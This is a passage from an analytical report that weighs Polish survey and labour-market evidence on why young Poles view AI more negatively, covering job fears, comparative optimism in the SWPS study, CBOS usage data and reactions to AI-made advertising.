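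This is the most direct evidence against ARC's explanation, although it comes from EU statistics, and averages can hide differences between groups. If companies hired fewer junior programmers but more young engineers and data analysts, young graduates as a whole would look fine while junior programmers struggled.

#### Exposed jobs and the companies that use AI

NASK, a Polish state research institute for computer networks and security, took part in a project on exposed occupations with the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work. According to NASK's *Dodatek Generatywna sztuczna inteligencja* (2025), the project also produced the ILO's 2025 global index of how exposed each occupation is to generative AI. The index estimates what AI could do in a job, not how many people have lost jobs, so it can't show either an effect of AI or a weak job market. Researchers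 can use it to sort occupations for the comparison described above.

Before AI can reduce hiring, companies have to use it. In *Sztuczna inteligencja w firmach*, Brohs, Łubińska and colleagues (2026) surveyed a stratified random sample of 1,822 employers between June and September 2025, in the 12 industries where they saw the most potential for AI. Only 23% of the companies used AI in their business processes, with a margin of error of about 2 points. Another 13% planned to use it or saw potential in it, 27% were undecided and 37% saw no use for it. Of the companies that used AI, 64% relied on free, publicly available tools. The share of companies using AI in the whole economy is probably lower, since the study left out industries with less potential for it.

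AI probably had not reduced the hiring of beginners across Poland by the summer of 2025, because so few companies used it and most of those used free tools. But a few large employers could have made it harder for beginners to get office jobs. Medium-sized and large firms in information technology, telecommunications and energy were the readiest to adopt AI, and one large firm may hire more graduates in a year than a hundred small ones. The companies most often named administrative posts as the place where they used or planned to use AI, and their most common reason for adopting it was to save time. The interviews are also more than a year old, and adoption has probably grown since.

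### Przegalińska's objection

Aleksandra Przegalińska, vice-rector for innovation and AI at Kozminski University in Warsaw, disputed the fears at the conference where OLX presented its survey. She said that AI has had no visible negative effect on employment so far, even in the United States, where it is most advanced, and that companies often blame it for layoffs they make for other reasons. She does not expect the effect to grow much over the next five years, except in some occupations. The main one she named was office work, done mostly by women, where she thought some jobs could disappear.

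American research supports her on employment as a whole, but less so on young people. Anthropic's March 2026 report on AI and the labour market found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers since late 2022. It also found "suggestive evidence that hiring of younger workers has slowed in exposed occupations," as quoted in FoxxeLabs' *New Research Shows Limited AI Job Displacement*. Anthropic sells AI, so it has little reason to exaggerate a slowdown. FoxxeLabs, a secondary source, also reports that Stanford economists found a 20% fall in hiring of young software developers.

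An earlier American study found a similar pattern. According to *Is AI a canary in the coal mine* (Desmarais, 2025), fewer people aged 22 to 25 were being hired in software engineering, customer service and marketing, while young people's employment was more likely to grow in fields less exposed to AI, such as nursing and retail. A weak economy alone does not easily explain this contrast. The labour-market analysts Desmarais consulted thought it was too early to see the effect in Europe.

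The best European evidence supports Przegalińska. AlphaGalileo's *AI Is Not Displacing Young Job Seekers* describes a study that used the complete Norwegian register of employers and employees from 2015 to March 2025. The researchers compared people aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed occupations with those in less exposed ones, before and after the release of ChatGPT. They found no displacement by AI so far, although Norwegians used generative AI more than any other Europeans in 2025. A full register avoids the sampling error of surveys, so the result is strong for its period. But the data end well before the AI agents that were widely reported in September 2026, and Norway's labour market may have protected beginners better than the American one.

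Przegalińska is therefore probably right about total employment but too sweeping about the United States, where there are signs of harm to beginners in jobs exposed to AI. Even if she is right about layoffs, AI could still harm young people who have never had a job and so cannot be laid off. If AI harms graduates, it will mostly be because companies never advertise jobs they would otherwise have filled, and companies do not announce those decisions.

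Her five-year forecast is harder to defend because it assumes either that AI will improve slowly or that companies will be slow to use it. Polish companies were slow to use it in 2025, but that is weak evidence for what will happen by 2031.

### Fear without lost jobs

ARC was explaining an opinion, and people can fear for their careers because of AI even if no one has yet lost a job to it. A graduate who gets no replies to job applications and keeps reading that AI replaces juniors may well blame AI. The Polish labour-market evidence is weak, which counts against the claim that young people already feel AI's effects at work, but only slightly against the claim that fear for jobs shapes their opinion.

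However, the fear does not seem to affect their plans much. 24 Kanal reports in *Українці не бояться, що ШІ забере роботу, але готові змінити професію* (2026) that 42% of the young Poles in the OLX survey said AI had no influence on their career choices. Junior specialists are also pessimistic for other reasons. In the figures Spider's Web published, 42% of them called the situation in their industry bad or very bad, more than the one in three who expected AI to harm their career.

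Worry about careers also seems to be much more common than a negative view of AI. Suppose that in ARC's survey 36% of people up to 35 answered "more negative" and 31% "more positive", which would match the middle row of the earlier table if a third chose neither. If 73% of them were at least moderately worried about their careers, as in the OLX survey, then at least half of the worried people did not answer "more negative". This is only a rough check because the two surveys covered different people, but it suggests that career worry alone seldom determines how people answer a balance question, and that some other factor must distinguish the worried people who see more harm from the rest.

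Young people who already have work may even like AI. Eurofound found that younger workers across the EU were more familiar with tools such as generative AI than older workers were, and more positive about them.

### Young Poles and AI-made advertising

Another survey reported in October 2026 suggests that some of the young people's hostility has little to do with work. Since 2 August, EU law has required companies in Poland to label AI-generated content. The advertising agency Tears of Joy commissioned a survey on how consumers react to the labels, and the youngest were the most hostile, according to WirtualneMedia.pl's *Młodzi nie kupują reklamy od AI. Prawie połowa deklaruje rezygnację z zakupu* (2026).

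| Reaction | All respondents | Aged 18 to 24 |
|---|---|---|
| An "AI-generated" label lowers trust in the brand | 53% | 73% |
| Would give up the purchase if AI had made the whole advertisement | 18% | 38% |

Chance is unlikely to explain these differences, even if the young group was small. A sample of 1,000 with the same age structure as CBOS's would include about 80 people aged 18 to 24. The margin of error on the gap between them and everyone else would be about 10 points, and both gaps are about 22 points. The 38% probably overstates how many people would actually give up a purchase, since respondents can say they would without having to do it. An agency may also profit if its clients conclude that cheap AI advertising drives customers away.

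Among those aged 18 to 24, 53% named artificial-looking pictures and characters as the most irritating thing in advertisements. Tokarz (2026), in *Polacy mówią dość. Reklamy AI wywołują falę rezygnacji z zakupów*, adds that 68% of the young regard AI advertisements as a short cut that saves brands money at the expense of quality, and that a large majority want real actors, places and props. Euronews' *Sztuczna inteligencja w reklamie. Najbardziej przeciwni są młodzi Polacy* (2026) describes older Poles as less critical.

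These are complaints about fakery and cheapness. Fear for jobs could still be behind some of them, because brands that save money with AI spend less on actors, photographers and copywriters, and marketing is one of the fields where young Americans have found it harder to get hired. But few people aged 18 to 24 plan a career in advertising, so concern for their own jobs can hardly explain a share of 73%.

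*Młodzi Polacy kupują z pomocą AI* (2026) also reports that about two thirds of those aged 18 to 35 use AI at least occasionally when deciding what to buy. Many young people seem content to ask AI which phone to choose but annoyed when a company uses AI to sell them one. They control the tool and can ignore its advice when they consult it themselves, but they don't choose whether a company uses it on them.

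That distinction could explain why ARC found more negative views in the age group most open to new technology. In the Tears of Joy survey, young people noticed the labels twice as often as older people. If young people judge AI partly by what others do with it, they may use it heavily themselves without being optimistic about it.

The two explanations predict different patterns of negative answers among young people. If fear for jobs is the main reason, negative answers should be most common among students and beginners in exposed fields such as programming and office work, and much rarer among young nurses and electricians. If the main reason is irritation with what AI produces, the nurses and electricians should be nearly as negative, because they see the same advertisements.

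## The SWPS study of who people think AI will harm

Poles expect AI to harm other people slightly more than themselves and those close to them. SWPS University found this in the autumn of 2025, when it asked 1,029 adults to estimate the risk for four kinds of people. The more distant the person, the higher the estimate, but the largest gap was under 4 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

The questions were part of the university's Polish Social Relations Survey 2025, which ran online in September and October. The sample was representative by sex, age, education and place of residence. Paweł Muniak, a psychologist at the university, wrote the report.

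### The task and the ratings

Respondents estimated how likely the development of AI was to negatively affect someone's working or private life in the coming months or years, on a scale from 0 ("completely impossible") to 100 ("quite certain"). They gave four estimates, one each for themselves or their family and friends, the average person in their town, the average citizen of their country and the average person in the world.

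Muniak shows the four mean ratings in a chart and gives the gaps between them as figures:

| Person rated | Mean rating compared with "you or those closest to you" |
|---|---|
| Average person in the respondent's town | +1.20 points |
| Average citizen of the country | +2.44 points |
| Average person in the world | +3.72 points |

The margin of error on each gap is about 0.9 points. Muniak's effect sizes imply a standard deviation (a measure of how much answers vary) of about 10.6 points, apparently after removing the differences between one respondent and another. The margin for random samples is then

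1.96 × 10.6 × √(2/1029) = 0.92

All three gaps are therefore larger than chance would easily produce, though the first is only just large enough. *AI will take everyone's job but mine*, published by the trade site Brandsit, exaggerates when it describes the perceived risk as "much higher" for others.

The order of the questions could have created part of the pattern. The method note lists them from the nearest person to the most distant and does not mention shuffling. Someone who sees four nearly identical questions in a row may assume the answers should differ and give a higher number each time. Asking half the sample in the opposite order would show how much the order affects the answers.

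The report's title, "It's not me that AI will replace", is also narrower than the question, which does not mention being replaced. A respondent could give a high rating because they expect fake videos or online fraud.

### Women, men and other groups

Women gave higher ratings than men for all four kinds of people, by 4.87 points on average. That is larger than the gap between the ratings for respondents' own circle and for the average person in the world. Some of the women's extra worry may be accurate, since women do most office work, where Aleksandra Przegalińska expects some job losses. But Muniak points out that women also reported higher risks in earlier research on COVID-19, which suggests a more general difference in how the sexes judge danger.

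The ratings rose with distance among both women and men. Muniak writes at one point that the rise is stronger in women, but the report's own test does not support this. If the pattern were identical in both sexes, a difference at least as large as the observed one would appear by chance in about 27 of 100 samples.

Muniak also found no evidence that the pattern or the general level of worry depended on age, education or work situation. The groups may still differ. Only 64 respondents were students, for example. If people's ratings typically vary by 20 points, the margin of error on the gap between students and everyone else is about 5 points, so the study could have missed a difference as large as the one between women and men.

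### Comparative optimism

"Comparative optimism" is psychologists' term for the tendency to rate one's own risks as lower than other people's. Muniak uses the older term "unrealistic optimism", from a 1980 paper by the psychologist Neil Weinstein. Researchers have found the same tendency in how people judge their risk of addiction, divorce and road accidents, and have found that students expect to earn more than other graduates.

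The usual explanation is that it protects people from anxiety. When the future is uncertain, people can accept that a danger is real and still feel safe by believing it will harm someone else. This is easier when they know little about that person. Respondents know how a sister or a close friend lives, and the friend's life resembles their own. They know almost nothing about "the average person in the world", so they can easily imagine someone more vulnerable.

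But people could give the same answers without any wish to feel safe. Cypryańska (2009) discusses explanations based on how people make comparisons, including focalism, the habit of concentrating on one side of a comparison and neglecting the other. A difference in information could also explain the answers. People judge their own risk partly from experience, so they give a low number if nothing bad has happened at work. They judge strangers' risk mostly from the news, which reports layoffs and fraud. The SWPS survey cannot separate these explanations because it had no questions about how anxious respondents were or where they got their information.

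### When feeling safer is correct

The main objection to calling this a bias is that many people really are safer than average. NASK's *Generatywna sztuczna inteligencja a polski rynek pracy* (2025) estimates that 5.08 million Polish jobs, about 30% of the total, are exposed to generative AI. A roofer is probably right to think that AI threatens the average worker more than it threatens roofers.

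In a hypothetical group of ten workers, three have exposed jobs and a 60% risk of harm from AI, and the other seven have a 10% risk. The average risk is (3 × 60 + 7 × 10)/10 = 25%. All ten know this and rate the average citizen's risk at 25%.

| | True risk | Own rating if everyone is accurate | Own rating if exposed workers are too hopeful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three exposed workers | 60% | 60 | 52 |
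| Seven other workers | 10% | 10 | 10 |
| Mean of all ten | 25% | 25 | 22.6 |
| Gap to the average citizen | | 0 | 2.4 |

If everyone is accurate, seven of the ten rate themselves as safer than average. So a survey finding that 70% of people think they are safer than average would not, by itself, prove bias. Comparing mean ratings is a better test. If everyone is right, the mean rating of people's own risk equals the mean rating of the average person's risk, so a gap between the two means that some ratings are wrong.

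The last column almost exactly reproduces the gap that SWPS found for the average citizen. The seven who feel safer than average are still right. The three who underestimate their risk rate themselves at 52, which is above the average citizen, so their ratings do not look optimistic. The gap of 2.44 points is therefore evidence that Poles as a group are somewhat too hopeful about themselves or too gloomy about others, but it does not show which people are mistaken. Brandsit goes too far in concluding that trainees and qualified professionals share an "illusion of invulnerability".

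This reasoning works for the comparison with the average citizen, because the sample represents the country, but not for the comparison with the average person in the world. Poles may face a lower or higher risk than people elsewhere, so the largest of the three gaps is also the hardest to interpret.

The result is also harder to interpret because one question covers respondents and their family and friends. Taken literally, it is about the chance that AI will harm at least one of them. If five people each had an independent 25% risk, that chance would be 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76%, compared with 25% for one average citizen. Few respondents will have thought of it this way, but any who did would have given a higher number for their own circle. The true bias could therefore be larger than 2.4 points. The question also can't show how people rate their own risk alone, since a parent who isn't worried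 about themselves may have been thinking of a daughter who works as a translator.

Muniak, quoted in Poland Insight's *AI Won't Replace Me*, warns that people who think the risk falls on others may see no need to act immediately themselves. That is plausible, but the report has no data on whether people with larger gaps prepare less. With gaps this small, comparative optimism is unlikely to be the main reason someone fails to learn new skills.

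### Fear of losing one's own job

In February 2026, the company UCE Research and the online therapy platform ePsycholodzy.pl asked 1,011 Polish adults online whether they feared losing their job that year. According to Poland Insight's *One in Six Poles Worried About Job Loss, Majority Feel Secure* (2026), 16.5% did, 71.6% did not, and 11.9% were unsure.

The published results do not show how many people named AI as the reason. The researchers mention AI only in their comments, where they say they think people with routine and administrative tasks may worry more as AI tools take over such work. Even if AI were behind every one of these fears, no more than 16.5% of adults surveyed would fear losing their job to it that year.

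That share understates how worried workers are, because it covers all adults, including pensioners with no job to lose. CBOS put a similar question only to people who work. *Nastroje na rynku pracy w lutym* (Badora 2026) reports that 27% of the 573 workers in its random sample thought they might lose their present job, and 69% did not. Workers made up 59% of the whole CBOS sample. If the same was true of the UCE sample, and everyone without a job said they had no such fear, the 16.5% would correspond to 28% of workers, almost the same as in the CBOS survey.

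CBOS did not ask about AI here either, but its results suggest that reasons other than AI matter a great deal. Among people who called the situation at their workplace bad, 61% thought they might lose their job, compared with 18% of those who called it good. The share was 31% in private companies outside farming and 17% in public institutions, although public offices do a lot of paperwork that AI can handle. Workers there seem to trust their employer not to dismiss them.

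In May 2026, 2.2% of Poles reported that they had lost a job or received fewer orders because of AI (Badora, 2026, *Czy sztuczna inteligencja (AI) jest zagrożeniem dla rynku pracy?*).

Surveys that do mention AI get varied answers about people's own work. In Pracuj.pl's *Paradoks AI* (2025), 32% worried about its effect on their current job. When the job site Praca.pl asked its users in early 2026 how AI would affect their work, 18% expected it to take over most of their tasks or force them to change profession, and 23% could not say. Pracuj.pl's larger share makes sense, because a worker can worry that AI will make a job duller or worse paid without expecting to lose it.

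Wording can change the result much more. 300Gospodarka (2026) reports a survey by ADP Research in which only 21% of workers in Poland thought their job was not at risk of elimination, whereas in the CBOS survey 69% did not expect to lose their job. Both results can be true, because more than half of that 69% answered "rather not", and someone who is fairly confident of keeping a job may still be unwilling to say that it faces no risk.

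### Why answers about the country are darker

Far more Poles expect AI to reduce the number of jobs (59% in the Pew results published by Rzeczpospolita) than fear for their own (16.5% in the UCE survey). Most of the difference probably has a simpler cause than comparative optimism.

If AI eliminated the jobs of 3% of workers and created none, everybody who answered "fewer jobs" would be correct, and 97% of workers would also be right to think their own job safe. Answers about the country can differ from answers about oneself by 40 points or more without anybody being biased, because the first are about whether something will happen to anyone and the second are about whether it will happen to one particular person. The time limits differ too, because UCE asked only about the current year.

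A balance question about AI in general has some of the same effect, because people can answer it with harm to others in mind. Pew's American survey of February 2026 is a better guide to the size of this effect than any comparison between Polish polls, because it asked about both society and respondents' own lives. Among people under 30 and among those aged 50 and over, the share expecting a negative impact on themselves was about 10 points lower than the share expecting one on society. If Poles are similar, ARC's figure of 31% negative answers overstates how many expect to be worse off personally, and ARC would have found about 21% if it had asked how AI affects respondents themselves.

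People do not always give milder answers to personal questions, though. In the Pollster survey, 79% of Poles feared that someone might make a deepfake (a realistic fake image or recording) of them, while 52% felt uneasy about AI's development. A deepfake is a specific harm that people can easily picture happening to them, whereas "the development of AI" also includes good things. Answers about society and about oneself are therefore comparable only when both questions name the same harm.

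### Whether the young feel more threatened

Muniak's results weaken the claim that young Poles feel more personally threatened by AI than older Poles do. The ratings were not significantly related to age, and the gap between ratings for people's own circle and ratings for others was no different among the young.

The evidence is limited because the analysis tested only for a steady rise or fall with age. It could have missed a peak in worry among people aged 25 to 34, like the one in the SW Research poll. The interviews also took place before spring 2026, when Pew found that young Poles had become much more concerned.

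More importantly, the question combined working and private life. If young people worried more about their careers and older people more about fraud, the two groups could still give similar ratings. Surveys about work alone find more fear among the young. In the Pracuj.pl survey, 38% of those aged 18 to 24 worried about AI's effect on their current job, compared with 32% overall, although a gap of 6 points could be chance if the young group numbered only about a hundred. The gap was wider in the 2024 CBOS survey, in which the youngest workers were nearly twice as likely as workers overall to think AI might replace them. Muniak's findings are therefore compatible with the career worries that Interia Biznes reported among young workers in the OLX survey. The young may well feel more threatened at work, but there is little sign that they expect AI to do more harm to their lives overall.

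## The CBOS survey of who uses AI in Poland

In May 2026, 36% of Polish adults told CBOS that they had used generative AI in the previous three months. Generative AI tools, such as ChatGPT, produce text, pictures or other content on request. Online surveys have found much higher shares of AI users, up to 84%. Young people use these tools far more than anyone else, yet ARC found them to be the more negative group, which counts against the idea that people come to like AI by using it.

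CBOS asked about AI in survey 433 of its regular series, between 7 and 17 May. The same mixed-mode survey also supplied the figures on internet access. It is a useful check on online panels because its random sample includes people who never go online. The group that panels miss is shrinking, though, as the share of adults who regularly use the internet rose by 3 percentage points in a year (CBOS, 2026).

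| Age | Used generative AI, all adults | Used generative AI, regular internet users |
|---|---|---|
| 18 to 24 | 81% | 81% |
| 25 to 34 | 62% | 65% |
| 35 to 44 | 51% | 51% |
| 45 to 54 | 30% | 33% |
| 55 to 64 | 18% | 22% |
| 65 and over | 8% | 15% |

People under 35 made up 22% of the sample but 44% of the AI users. Litwin and Czarnecka also report that 60% of graduates had used AI tools, compared with 35% of people with secondary education and 10% of those with basic vocational training. The share of users rises from 28% in villages to 49% in cities of half a million or more. These differences overlap, since older Poles are less likely to have a degree.

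### What people use it for, and why others do not

At least once a week, 70% of users look up a fact or an answer with generative AI, 54% ask it for practical advice on things like cooking or travel, 47% use it for learning and 45% for work. Only 9% discuss personal matters with it that often. Since users make up 36% of Polish adults, at least a quarter of all Polish adults (70% of 36%) use generative AI weekly.

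Litwin and Czarnecka sorted users by how often they used AI for each of six purposes. The largest group, 44%, were sporadic users. "Pragmatic" users, 33%, turned to AI for information, advice and work but not for company or entertainment. The remaining 23% used it often for nearly everything.

CBOS let non-users choose any number of reasons from a list. Two thirds (66%) had felt no need for AI, 30% did not know how to use it, 28% did not trust its answers and 25% worried about privacy or the safety of their data. Fewer thought using AI was wrong or against their beliefs (13%) or had not known that such tools existed (10%).

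Young non-users gave different reasons from older ones. Among those aged 18 to 24, 60% did not trust AI's answers, but this figure rests on only 16 people. Combining everyone under 35 gives 72 non-users, which is enough for a rough comparison:

| Reason for not using AI | Under 35 | 35 and over | Difference (points) | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not trust its answers | 49% | 26% | 23 | 12 |
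| Consider it wrong or against their beliefs | 27% | 11% | 16 | 11 |

Young people who do not use AI are therefore more likely than older non-users to object to it on principle, but most young people use it. Non-users who object on principle make up about 8% of all adults under 35 (27% of the 31% who do not use AI) and about 8% of those aged 35 and over (11% of the 73% who do not), so they are unlikely to explain why ARC found young people more negative.

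### Why other surveys find so many more users

| Survey | Who was asked | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBOS, May 2026 | 1,041 adults from the population register | Generative AI in the past three months | 36% |
| KPMG, November 2024 to January 2025 | 1,082 people with internet access | AI of any kind, at least once every few months | 69% |
| Pollster, March 2026 | 1,021 adults, online | Being an "active user", with no definition | 61% |
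| Money.pl, reported October 2026 | Not stated in its summary | Using AI "regularly" | 48.6% |

The 69% comes from KPMG's *Sztuczna inteligencja w Polsce* (2025), which presents the Polish part of a 47-country study by a University of Melbourne team. The 84% comes from the same study and includes anyone who uses AI in any form.

KPMG reports nearly twice as many users as CBOS. The time periods in the questions cannot explain the difference, because "every few months" is close to "in the past three months". The difference is more puzzling because KPMG's survey took place more than a year earlier, when fewer people had probably tried AI.

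Leaving out people who are offline explains a small part of the gap between the KPMG and CBOS figures. Counting only regular internet users raises the CBOS share from 36% to about 43%. KPMG also notes that its respondents in each country were educated, which would raise its figure further, since 60% of graduates in the CBOS survey used AI.

Much of the remaining difference probably comes from how the surveys defined AI. CBOS asked only about generative tools, while KPMG also counted voice assistants and other kinds of AI. Someone who only asks a phone to set a timer could therefore count as an AI user in KPMG's survey but not in CBOS's. KPMG found that, among Poles who used AI at work, 70% used general-purpose generative tools and 49% used voice assistants.

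Money.pl's figure of 48.6% for regular AI use depends on what people understand by "regularly", since they may disagree on whether weekly use is regular or occasional. Money.pl's *Zapytali ludzi o sztuczną inteligencję. Oto kto i jak często używa* (2026) reports that another 28% use AI from time to time. The combined total of about 77% is safer to compare with other surveys than the 48.6%.

#### A check on online panels

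Pollster surveyed members of the public online and matched them to the population by sex, age, education and size of town, so its results by age can be compared with those of CBOS. Pollster counted 131 active users among 162 people aged 18 to 29 (81%) and 96 among 241 people aged 60 and over (40%). These percentages are approximate because Pollster gives different sizes for the same age groups elsewhere in its report. The CBOS data imply about 72% for the younger group and 10% for the older one.

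The older people in Pollster's sample appear to be about four times as likely to use AI as older Poles in general. Internet access can't explain this, since only 15% to 22% of regular internet users in the two oldest CBOS groups had used generative AI. People who join survey panels may be unusually keen on technology. Pollster may also have used a looser definition of AI use. If it counted as active users a third of the people CBOS counts as non-users, that would roughly explain the differences in both age groups.

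If panels contain too many AI users, ARC's five-point lead for the positive answer is in more doubt. In the 2024 CBOS survey, the net balance was 43 points higher among users than among non-users. The 2026 figures imply that 69% of people under 35 and 34% of those aged 35 to 64 use generative AI. Suppose that ARC's panel contained 80% and 50%, and that the 43-point difference still held. The panel would then overstate the net balance by about 5 points among the young (0.11 × 43) and 7 among the older group (0.16 × 43). The overall error would be about 6 points, which is more than ARC's lead. The comparison between young and old would change by only about 2 points, because the error affects both groups.

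### Whether using AI makes people favourable to it

In Poland, people who use AI or know more about it tend to view it more favourably. CBOS found this in 2024, and Pew found it in 2026. In Pew's survey, 35% of Poles who had heard a lot about AI were mainly concerned about it, compared with 51% of those who had heard nothing.

Age accounts for part of Pew's 16-point gap, because young Poles have heard more about AI and are less concerned about it. If concern depended only on age, Pew's age figures imply that about 43% of those who had heard a lot about AI would be mainly concerned, compared with at most about 51% of those who had heard nothing, which is roughly the level among people aged 50 and over. Age could then explain at most about 8 of the 16 points. Both estimates assume that concern rose equally among people aged 35 to 49 and those aged 50 and over between 2025 and 2026.

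Education is a less likely explanation. Pollster found that 52% of Poles at every level of education felt uneasy about AI's development. However, 63% of graduates called AI a great achievement, compared with 52% of people with primary or vocational education.

Even a link that remains after allowing for age and education could come entirely from distrustful people avoiding AI, as part of the 2024 gap must. Imagine 100 people, of whom 40 are optimists and 60 are sceptics. AI tools appear, and 60% of the optimists start using them, but only 30% of the sceptics do:

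| | Optimists | Sceptics | Share of optimists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 24 | 18 | 57% |
| Non-users | 16 | 42 | 28% |

Users are now twice as likely as non-users to be optimists, although nobody has changed their mind. The reasons CBOS collected show that opinion does affect use in this way. Distrust was at least part of the reason that 28% of non-users, or about 18% of all adults, didn't use AI. But the most common reason was having no need for it, so much non-use has little to do with disliking AI.

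Trends over time don't support the claim either, since awareness of AI and concern about it both rose between Pew's 2025 and 2026 surveys. Knowing more about AI could still reassure people if bad news over the same period alarmed them more than that knowledge reassured them. To separate the two effects, a pollster would have to survey the same people before and after they started using AI and compare them with people who never started.

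### Why the heaviest users may be more negative

AI use is 35 points higher among people under 35 than among those aged 35 to 64. If use caused the whole 43-point difference in net balance between users and non-users in 2024, the higher use alone would make the young group's net balance 15 points higher (0.35 × 43). ARC's results imply that it was at least 7 points lower. Either AI use has a much weaker effect, or other influences on the young outweigh it.

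Frequent users may encounter more of AI's faults. In the Pollster survey, 58% of people aged 18 to 29 said they had believed false information made by AI, compared with 44% of those aged 60 and over. Pollster points out that people can only admit to mistakes they have discovered, so the young may be better at noticing that they were fooled. They are also less careful, since 39% of young users accept AI's answers without checking them, compared with 29% of all users.

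Young users are also more worried about what AI is doing to *them*:

| Among active AI users | Aged 18 to 29 | Aged 60 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Fear losing their creativity | 46% | 24% |
| Fear becoming addicted to AI | 33% | 11% |
| Feel that their ability to think for themselves has weakened | 26% | 13% |
| Doubt their own skills compared with AI | 21% | 8% |

All four differences are larger than chance would easily produce in random samples of this size. Everyone in the table uses AI, so a higher rate of use among the young can't explain why they are more worried. They may use it more intensively, or for things that matter more to them. In the CBOS survey, 84% of the school and university students who used AI used it for learning at least weekly, and 40% did so daily or almost daily. Students who have a chatbot write their essays have more reason to worry about losing the ability to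 think than pensioners who ask it for recipes.

The reasons people start using AI probably differ with age too. Few older Poles use AI, so those who do are likely to be people who wanted to try it. Four in five young adults use it, so those users must include many who have doubts about it but find it useful or worry about falling behind their classmates. Among Pollster's active users of all ages, only 55% said using AI gave them pleasure. High use among the young is therefore weak evidence that they approve of AI.

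The answers to Pollster's general questions are consistent with this. Among those aged 18 to 29, 48% called AI a great achievement of humanity, compared with 64% of those aged 60 and over. The younger group was no more uneasy about AI's development, at 49% compared with 58%. A group can have a lower net balance because fewer of its members are impressed by AI, even if they are no more uneasy about it.

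#### Personal fear for work

Fear of losing work to AI explains less than ARC suggests, at least if it means people's fear of losing their own work soon. In survey 433, CBOS asked whether people were afraid that they would soon lose their job or some of their orders because of AI. Badora reports that 7% said yes and 91% said no. The share who said yes was 11% among those aged 18 to 24 and 9% among those aged 25 to 34. It was about 10% for everyone under 35 and 6% for older adults, a difference that could be due to chance.

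People aged 25 to 34 were the most likely to say they had already lost work to AI. The share was 6%, about three times as high as among everyone else, but that is only about nine respondents. Even if all the young people who feared for their work or had already lost some gave ARC a negative answer, most of the negative answers among the young would have to come from others. Some of these people may expect AI to harm their careers later, which the CBOS question about the near future would not cover.

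In the CBOS survey, administrative and office staff were the employees most likely to fear losing work to generative AI (18%), even though 54% of them had used it. Among managers and graduate specialists, 71% had used it but only 8% had this fear. The fear seems to depend more on how easily AI could replace someone than on how much that person uses it. This evidence only compares occupations, because Badora does not compare users and non-users directly.

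#### Gloom about the future in general

The young may also be more negative about AI because they are more negative about the future as a whole. Pollster asked people twice how they saw the future, once in general and once with AI in mind:

| Age | Question | Positive | Neutral | Negative | Net balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 29 | In general | 30% | 25% | 45% | −15 |
| 18 to 29 | With AI in mind | 25% | 41% | 34% | −9 |
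| 60 and over | In general | 42% | 23% | 35% | +7 |
| 60 and over | With AI in mind | 36% | 36% | 28% | +8 |

The young were 22 points gloomier than the older group when Pollster did not mention AI, and 17 points gloomier when it did. Mentioning AI therefore did not widen the gap between the generations, and mainly moved people of both ages into the middle group. If ARC's younger respondents were similarly gloomy in general, they could have given more negative answers about AI without objecting to AI in particular. ARC could test this by asking the same balance question about another subject, such as the economy or social media.
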